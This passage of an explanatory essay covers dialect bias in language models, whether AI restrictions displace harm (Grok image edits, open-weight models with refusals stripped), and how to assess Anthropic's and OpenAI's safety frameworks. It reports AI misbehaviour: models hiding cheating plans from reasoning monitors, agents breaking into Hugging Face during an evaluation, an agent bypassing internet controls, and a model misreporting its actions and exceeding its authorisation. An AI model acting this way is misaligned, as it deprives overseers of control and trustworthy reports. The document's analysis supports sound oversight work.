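| Covert (the prompt contains only dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The minus sign on the first figure comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The journal article omits it, but only a negative value fits the statistical test that both versions report.

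Overt favourability rose by 1.27 points. Covert favourability rose by only 0.12, which could easily be chance, so the hidden bias stayed about the same. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback worsens the discrepancy between overt and covert bias. The gap did grow, from 0.93 to 2.08 points, but almost entirely because overt favourability rose. A developer who tested only for overt bias would still have wrongly concluded that it had solved most of the problem.

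Covert bias can also affect decisions. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit defendants in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. These results show that the associations are strong enough to change an outcome, but they aren't estimates of actual injustice, because no real court would decide a case this way.

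### Replications and objections

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways, so a cleaner test is to compare the same model with and without training on human preferences. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) did this using three training methods on a small Llama 3 model and one on a Mistral model. Covert bias hardly changed in either model, while overt bias was easier to shift.

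Two of their findings complicate the original account. Their models' overt attitudes to African Americans were also unfavourable, so training had not made the models overtly favourable while leaving them covertly hostile. Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very good and very bad traits, and standard English with neutral ones, so it treated the two unequally but was not simply hostile to the dialect.

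Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reported something closer to real displacement in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared Llama 3 70B with and without safety training. In the explicit test, the model rated statements such as one linking "black" with "revolver". In the implicit test, it had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", so an unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

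| Biased responses | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit test | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit test | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues explain the rise by showing that the trained model tended to interpret "black" as a colour, so it didn't apply what it had learned about race. When they altered a smaller model's activations so that it represented the words as racial, its implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

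But if the model was interpreting the words as colours, it is less clear that the implicit test measured racial bias. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's figure was 38.5%, which leans slightly the other way. The study also shares an author with the original dialect work, so it isn't a fully independent check.

The basic finding about dialect has held up better. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on words that a landlord, neighbour or prospective roommate might use about someone. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than American English in judgements of tenants but worse in judgements of roommates. The study measured word probabilities, not decisions about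 housing.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) is closer to ordinary use, since researchers and companies ask models to label text. Of 19 models, 18 rated speakers of African American English as more toxic and 16 rated them as less intelligent. Many of the individual gaps were small, and 121 of the 304 comparisons across all models and tasks were statistically significant.

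*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested whether models treat any unusual spelling as a sign of carelessness. It randomly altered about half the words in standard German sentences. On every trait except friendliness, all the models were more biased against real dialect than against the altered text.

There is more disagreement about whether naming a group reduces bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate paired tweets on 12 traits. The gap in ratings between dialects was wider when a model saw both tweets together, as it might when ranking job applicants. In that setting, telling the model which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further in two of the three models. Naming a dialect isn't the same as naming a race, but the result is a reason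 not to assume that safety training has dealt with all explicit bias.

Restrictions can depend on explicit words too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open-weight models by having them complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in dialect and didn't mention race, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were less sanitised. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results. A developer who saw refusals fall for dialect speakers could mistake this for better service when the restriction just hadn't been triggered.

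Some changes may reduce covert bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary answers with answers that follow step-by-step reasoning and, as its title indicates, reports a selective reduction in implicit bias. However, a developer has to measure covert bias separately to know whether a change has helped.

The same problem arises outside bias research. In experiments where developers penalised a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning, the model sometimes learned to leave out the plan but kept cheating.

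### Grok's image editing

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

The first restriction came on January 9, when Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Fortune (2026) reported that the vast majority of users had lost access to the feature, and that xAI could in theory identify paying customers more easily if they misused it. Experts, regulators and victims told reporters that the restriction did not solve the problem.

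The new limit stopped most users only from requesting image edits by replying to Grok in public. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the same day that the separate Grok app still made images for free. The Verge found that editing was also still free on X itself, and Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed it. Users could edit pictures on the desktop site or by holding a finger on an image in the X app.

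By January 14, X had announced a second restriction. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, anywhere. X would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images were illegal. TechSpot named the United Kingdom as one place where this block applied.

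| Way of using Grok | After January 9 | After the second announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Public reply to Grok on X | Paying users only | No edits of real people into revealing clothing |
| Editing tools on X's site and in its app | Still free | Location block where the images are illegal |
| Separate Grok app and website | Still free | Not mentioned |

The announcement didn't end the problem. Matthews (2026), in the Washington Times, reported that on January 15 staff at The Verge could still edit images, including to undress people. Paul Bouchaud of the research nonprofit AI Forensics told Wired that his team could still generate photorealistic nudity on Grok's own website, including kinds that Grok refused to make on X.

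X declined to tell Ars Technica whether it was closing the remaining routes. On January 14, Musk invited users to reply if they could "actually break Grok image moderation". X later added a setting that lets people stop Grok from editing photos they upload to X. Engadget reported that users had discovered the setting without any announcement. The setting would not obviously stop someone from copying a photo to Grok's website.

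These tests show that other routes stayed open, but not how many people used them. The first restriction probably reduced one harm because, as Ars Technica pointed out, images made through the remaining routes stayed out of X's public feed. A victim may suffer less if nobody publishes the picture. But the person who made it can still send it to the victim's classmates or use it for blackmail, and outsiders can no longer count it. If every user had moved from public replies to the private tools, a researcher watching Grok's posts would have stopped seeing these images, even if people were making as many as before.

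xAI could settle much of this from its own records. It could count edits of real people across X, the app and the website for the two weeks before and after each restriction, then check how many accounts stopped making such images and how many switched routes. People often use different accounts in different places, so the count of switches would be a minimum.

### Models with the refusals removed

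Someone who leaves a restricted service can instead run an open-weight model with its trained refusals removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) looked for these on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. It found that users published 3,471 of them between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that can run on an ordinary computer.

The copies make the models hard to withdraw. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, often in other people's accounts and sometimes on other sites. About half of the copies came from three accounts, so enforcement could usefully target those accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face. A new count could show whether other users have replaced those copies, which would be a small direct test of displacement.

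10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. People could use the rest for honest or harmful purposes. These labels describe what a program is for, so they don't measure whether anyone ran it or how much damage it did.

None of these figures measures how many people moved from a restricted service. Hobbyists would make many of these models even if ChatGPT and Claude refused nothing, and one person can publish hundreds. The growth in programs also doesn't closely follow the growth in models. New programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with growth starting to accelerate in mid-2025. Model production surged only that November, when a tool called Heretic made it possible to remove refusals with a single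 command. 10a Labs thinks the earlier rise in programs had more to do with Ollama, software that makes it easy to install and run a model.

If that is right, the number of unrestricted models matters less than how easily an ordinary person can use one. Ollama made this easier, and some of the programs go further by offering a model through a Telegram chat account, which takes no technical skill to use. Venice.ai sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens. Each of these probably raises the share of blocked users who try elsewhere.

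How many people succeed after switching to another model depends on what they want. About 41% of the models and copies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which makes them tiny compared with the leading services' models. A small model can write abusive messages or sexual roleplay well enough. Someone who wanted Mythos 5 to turn a browser crash into a working attack would be much less likely to succeed after switching, since even Opus 4.8 rarely managed it. Harm that requires rare skill should therefore be the least likely to move elsewhere when the best models are restricted, as long as open models lag behind.

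Less is known about people who leave companion chatbots, which serve as friends or romantic partners. Replika removed erotic conversation in early 2023, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025. Some users of each app wrote online about moving to rivals, but those posts come from the people who cared most. A fall in Character.AI's teenage accounts would also be ambiguous, since a teenager who leaves may be seeing more of his friends or talking to an app that doesn't check his age.

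### Evidence that restrictions reduce harm

These cases raise the worry that restrictions only move harm around. Criminologists once had the same worry about locks, street lighting and police patrols, and have tested it for decades.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 100 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in a minority of cases. About as often, it fell in nearby places that the measure didn't cover, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) combined studies of larger areas and found no significant overall evidence of either effect.

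CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that 38 of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement found signs of some form of it. This count is less reassuring, but the reviews don't necessarily conflict, because a study can find some displacement and still find a large net reduction. The opening example would count as a study that found displacement because 120 people succeeded elsewhere, even though the restriction prevented 680 harms.

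Displacement is probably more common among people using AI than among burglars. A burglar who gives up on a well-lit street has to travel to another one and learn about it, while an AI user can open a second chatbot in seconds. Someone who makes sexual images for a living, or works for a hostile state, will also try harder than a bored teenager. The crime studies are good evidence against assuming that every blocked person moves, but researchers can't use them to work out the percentage who would leave one AI service for another.

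Bans on online communities are a closer comparison, because members can also move quickly and for free. After Reddit closed several hateful forums in 2015, many of their members stopped using the site, and those who stayed posted far less hate speech. This was an improvement for Reddit, but data from Reddit alone can't show what the members who left did elsewhere. Researchers later followed two banned communities to websites their members had set up. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but in one, the remaining members became more hostile.

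A restriction on an AI service could split users in a similar way. Most casual users might give up, while a few determined ones move to an unrestricted model and do more there than before. The net reduction could still be large, but a developer that counted only lost users would overlook the people most likely to cause serious harm.

### Data that would separate movement from reduction

The estimate needs figures from the restricted service, from the places where users might go, and from somewhere without the restriction. Suppose a company blocks a kind of image editing in one country but not in another of similar size. The figures below are invented monthly totals of abusive images.

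| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted country, this service | 1,000 | 200 |
| Restricted country, other tools | 500 | 720 |
| Unrestricted country, this service | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unrestricted country, other tools | 500 | 600 |

In the restricted country, other tools produced 220 more images after the block. They also produced 100 more in the second country, where nothing had changed, so only 120 of the increase looks like displacement. The service's own figure fell by 800, so the net reduction is again 680. Without the second country for comparison, an analyst would have attributed all 220 to the restriction. The method assumes that both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is more plausible if their trends matched for several months beforehand.

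X's location blocks could have supported a comparison like this, although users can disguise their location. A company can also apply a restriction to randomly chosen accounts first. OpenAI could have done this with ChatGPT's router and compared what the two groups did. Deliberately leaving a dangerous capability open to half the users would be hard to defend, but restrictions often reach some users a few days later than others anyway, for technical reasons.

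The figures for other tools are the hardest to get. Rival companies would have to count the same kind of request in the same way and share at least the totals. Displaced users may also spread across so many tools that no single company notices them. If a rival normally sees 50,000 such requests a month and the number varies by 2,000, it can't detect an extra 120.

Surveys can provide some of the missing information. After a refusal, a developer could ask users whether they got the answer elsewhere. Honest users whose questions were wrongly blocked might well reply, but most people planning a crime won't. If the restriction is hidden, the developer can't ask without revealing it, and so loses one of its few ways of learning about displacement.

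Counts of the harm itself avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on which tool someone used. These could be reports of undressed images from victims, schools and police, or the number of known software flaws that attackers exploit before anyone repairs them. Such figures arrive late and have many causes, and a publicity campaign can raise the number of reports while abuse is falling. But they are the only figures on this list that would include an image made on a private computer with a model nobody monitors.

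## Judging a developer's safety commitment

Figures on harm arrive late, so people often have to judge a restriction by what its developer has promised. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. A framework can leave the company free to do almost anything, even if it looks like a guarantee.

### How to read a promise

Four steps bring out most of what a promise is worth:

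1. Copy the exact words, with the date and version number.
2. Decide whether the promise limits what the company builds, who gets access, how the model behaves, or only what the company reports.
3. Find the test that would show a broken promise, who applies it, and what follows from failure.
4. Compare the wording with later versions.

The exact words of a commitment matter because one document can contain promises of very different strength. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is an example.

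| Subject | Anthropic's wording | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | "will maintain or improve on" | Weaker protections |
| Reports on the risks of its models | "every 3-6 months" | A seventh month without a report |
| Its own recommendations on sabotage by AI systems | "expect to continually be able to meet" | Nothing, since an expectation can only turn out wrong |
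| Goals in its safety roadmap | "not hard commitments" | Nothing, though Anthropic grades its progress in public |

The second step is to separate promises that people often lump together. A pause in training limits what the company builds, trusted access limits who can use the model, and a trained refusal limits how the model behaves. A system card only reports information, so a company can fully keep a promise to report and still sell a dangerous model.

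The third step can draw on how a developer handled an earlier failure. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several shortfalls, including finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed testing. The delay was probably harmless, and the company deserves some credit for reporting it. But Anthropic itself wrote the rule, found the breach, assessed the damage and relaxed the rule. The commitment would be stronger if someone outside the company did at least one of these things.

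Anthropic makes the fourth step fairly easy, because it lists every version with its date and offers marked-up copies of most of the recent revisions. The list has no marked-up copy of version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, so readers have to compare it with the previous version themselves.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 2.2 (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It tied each dangerous ability to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards that had to be in place once a model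 had that ability.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| A model helps expert teams develop new biological weapons | Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as the existing ASL-3, covering more uses |
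| A model automates AI research | A written case that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work on roadmap goals, with progress described in Risk Reports |
| Regular reporting | Key materials from tests and deployments | Risk Reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic's old pledge was never absolute. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

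Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can make that argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers the situation where a competitor is close behind and careless, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on the speed of AI research, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would trigger neither.

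Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite in the post announcing it. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle how high the risk was either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competition than in safety. Third, one company might not be able to build some future safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which describes its own highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible".

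That last reason explains why Anthropic wouldn't promise the safeguard, but not why it dropped the pledge to pause, which is meant for cases where a company can't build the safeguard in time. The justification for dropping the pledge has to be competition. If Anthropic paused and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is plausible, but it depends on how far behind a pause would put the company and how much its presence at the front helps, and both are hard for an outsider to check.

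In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the main change as the end of a commitment to hold back potentially unsafe models even if someone else has released one first. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers against weapons partly to comply with the old policy, and it hasn't withdrawn them. It therefore goes too far to call AI companies' safety commitments worthless, as thezvi reports some people now do.

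Williams and Freund were fairly negative about Anthropic dropping the pledge at first, but became more positive. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was real, because of the sacrifice involved, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends the release will attract much less attention. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because it had so much to lose by doing so.

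Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve it if comparisons with competitors play a major part in the decision to go ahead. An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Williams and Freund suggest some inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals.

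Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the revisions are mixed evidence of its commitment to safety. In April, it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which took a little control away from management. It also clarified that it might pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 8, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That may be sincere, but nobody could show that the company had failed to consider it.

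Before version 3.4, Anthropic promised to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change to protect sensitive information as the company grows, but fewer people can now compare the full reports with the public ones.

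The other change concerns the threshold for automated AI research. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its earlier speed, but AI tools restored it to that speed. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, even though half the progress depended on the tools, because it argues that the threshold is for a dramatic acceleration. But the same threshold determines which models count as highly capable, so the definition also affects when Anthropic has to delay or hire an outside reviewer.

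None of this governs whether users can see a restriction. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to classifiers that are hard to get past but doesn't mention notifying the people they block. It could stop telling users when its biology filters block them without breaking that commitment. If it considered the change noteworthy, it would have to mention it in its next Risk Report.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

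OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which sets safeguards according to how capable a model is in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch, as a precaution.

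A few days later, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaching California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. According to Fortune (2026), these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI reroutes risky security requests to an older model, but this doesn't answer the complaint because it restricts users, not the model's own conduct.

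OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them for any model that is High in cybersecurity, with or without that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

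That clarification is weaker because OpenAI explained an ambiguous rule on the same day it relied on the explanation, which left the company both defining the rule and judging its own compliance. OpenAI may still have always meant the rule that way. Earlier system cards could show this if OpenAI applied the same two conditions in them to a model it had no immediate reason to excuse. OpenAI's defence also needs evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and an evaluator should ask which test established that and what score would have changed the decision.

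Fortune's article, published five days after the launch, reports an accusation and a denial. It doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, and anyone citing the case should first check whether California has acted on it.

### What the laws cover

The complaint shows how a voluntary promise can become legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Fortune, it also bans misleading statements about compliance. Williams and Freund also mention quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so a law like this may tempt companies to promise less.

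The European Union's AI Act places comparable duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice gives the details in its chapter on safety and security, and developers who follow the code are expected to produce reports on both. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) on the legal site Mondaq. That is too late for the Act to apply to any of the cases here.

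A company's best-known promises may not be legally binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Someone who thinks Anthropic has broken a promise in the policy would have to find the same promise in the framework before calling it a breach of the law.

The duties that Anthropic, Fortune, and Williams and Freund describe all concern catastrophic risk, and none requires telling a user that a particular answer was restricted. These are short summaries, so the full texts of the three laws could still contain such a duty. The EU Act does require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but a user who knows this may still not know that an answer was restricted.

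The ban on misleading statements probably wouldn't fill the gap. According to Fortune, it covers what a company says about compliance with its framework. If a developer falsely told customers that it always announced a switch to a weaker model, the ban would apply only if the framework dealt with such switches. General consumer law against deceptive advertising might fit better, particularly for customers who had paid for the stronger model.

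### GPT-6 Astra and trusted access

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra show how a framework applies to a more dangerous model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

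OpenAI then released a public version of the model that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and gave a small group of selected testers access to the full capability. The promise therefore limits access and the model's behaviour, but the capability remains in the weights.

For ordinary users, most of the restriction is visible. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT or Codex may have to review an action flagged by the safeguards, and that a flagged task sent through the API stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop tasks, and that they could affect legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A user will notice a stopped task but may blame a slow one on a busy server, so an evaluator should check whether OpenAI labels delays caused by the safeguards.

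The case for giving some people more access depends on vetting them. When Anthropic planned a similar system in 2024, it intended to vet each partner for general trustworthiness and the benefit of the proposed use, and described this vetting as a "compensating control" for weaker filters. Its policy already required less of deployments to trusted users, which needed a combination of access controls and monitoring, than of systems open to everyone, which had to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards.

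In a trusted access programme, the quality of the vetting and monitoring matters as much as the quality of a classifier, and outsiders usually know much less about it. To judge such a programme, they would need to know how many people have access, what share of applicants the developer rejects, whether it monitors what approved users do, and how quickly it can cut off a stolen account. Rejected applicants also need a reason and a way to appeal. Otherwise the programme may favour large companies that the developer already knows, while the maintainer of a small software library, who may have more urgent flaws to fix, gets only the public version.

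### Does access determine the harm?

Critics argue that restricting access to a dangerous capability does not remove the danger. Developers answer that a capability does harm only when someone uses it, so the risk depends on who can use it. OpenAI also wants defenders to have these tools, which is possible only if someone builds them.

Arithmetic supports the developers on ordinary misuse. Suppose one user in a million would carry out a serious attack with the model's help. Cutting access from 100 million people to 1,000 would reduce the expected number of attackers from 100 to 0.001, even before any vetting. A classifier is unlikely to achieve a reduction that large.

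But the same restriction does little about harm that doesn't pass through a user's account.

| How the harm happens | Does restricting access help? |
|---|---|
| A member of the public misuses the model | Yes, a great deal |
| Someone steals a vetted user's account | Partly, because there are fewer accounts to steal and watch |
| Someone steals the weights | No, this depends on the developer's security |
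| An employee misuses an unrestricted internal version | Only if the restriction also covers staff |
| The model exceeds its instructions during testing | No |

The last row describes something that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, with no involvement from the public. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

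Anthropic's own revisions divide the risks in a similar way. In 2025, it said that its biological weapons scenario involved many people getting an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak than theft. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Access controls address much of the first risk but almost none of the second. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry also guard against insiders, including even a company's chief executive, once models can greatly accelerate AI research.

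The developers are right about misuse by the public, but the critics are right about theft, insiders and the model's own conduct, so a framework that relies on trusted access alone leaves some of these risks unaddressed. The critics' position also has a drawback, because a company that declines to build a model denies it to defenders, and a competitor may build something similar with weaker controls.

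### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's pauses went further than restricting access. On August 18, it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28. In September, after an agent in training got past controls on its internet access, the company paused more. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes its plan to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

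OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests, it described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

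A pause in training limits what the company builds, but shelving a finished model doesn't, because the company still has the weights and can use them. In that respect, the shelved release is the most extreme form of restricted access, with no public users. It protects customers from a model that misreports its own actions, but it protects OpenAI's own systems, and anything connected to them, only if staff have stopped running the model there or have contained it properly.

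These decisions are better evidence of restraint than a promise, because OpenAI gave something up to make them. It shelved the model just before its developer conference, where it has announced products in the past. But they don't bind the company next time. Jain referred to a bar without giving a number that outsiders could check, and OpenAI's condition for resuming training depends on its own confidence. OpenAI paused training without needing any outside body's agreement, and it can resume the same way.

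Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It did so months after dropping its pledge, so a company may pause even if it hasn't promised to. A written pledge would still have given outsiders a standard for judging whether either company stopped soon enough and fixed the problem before resuming.
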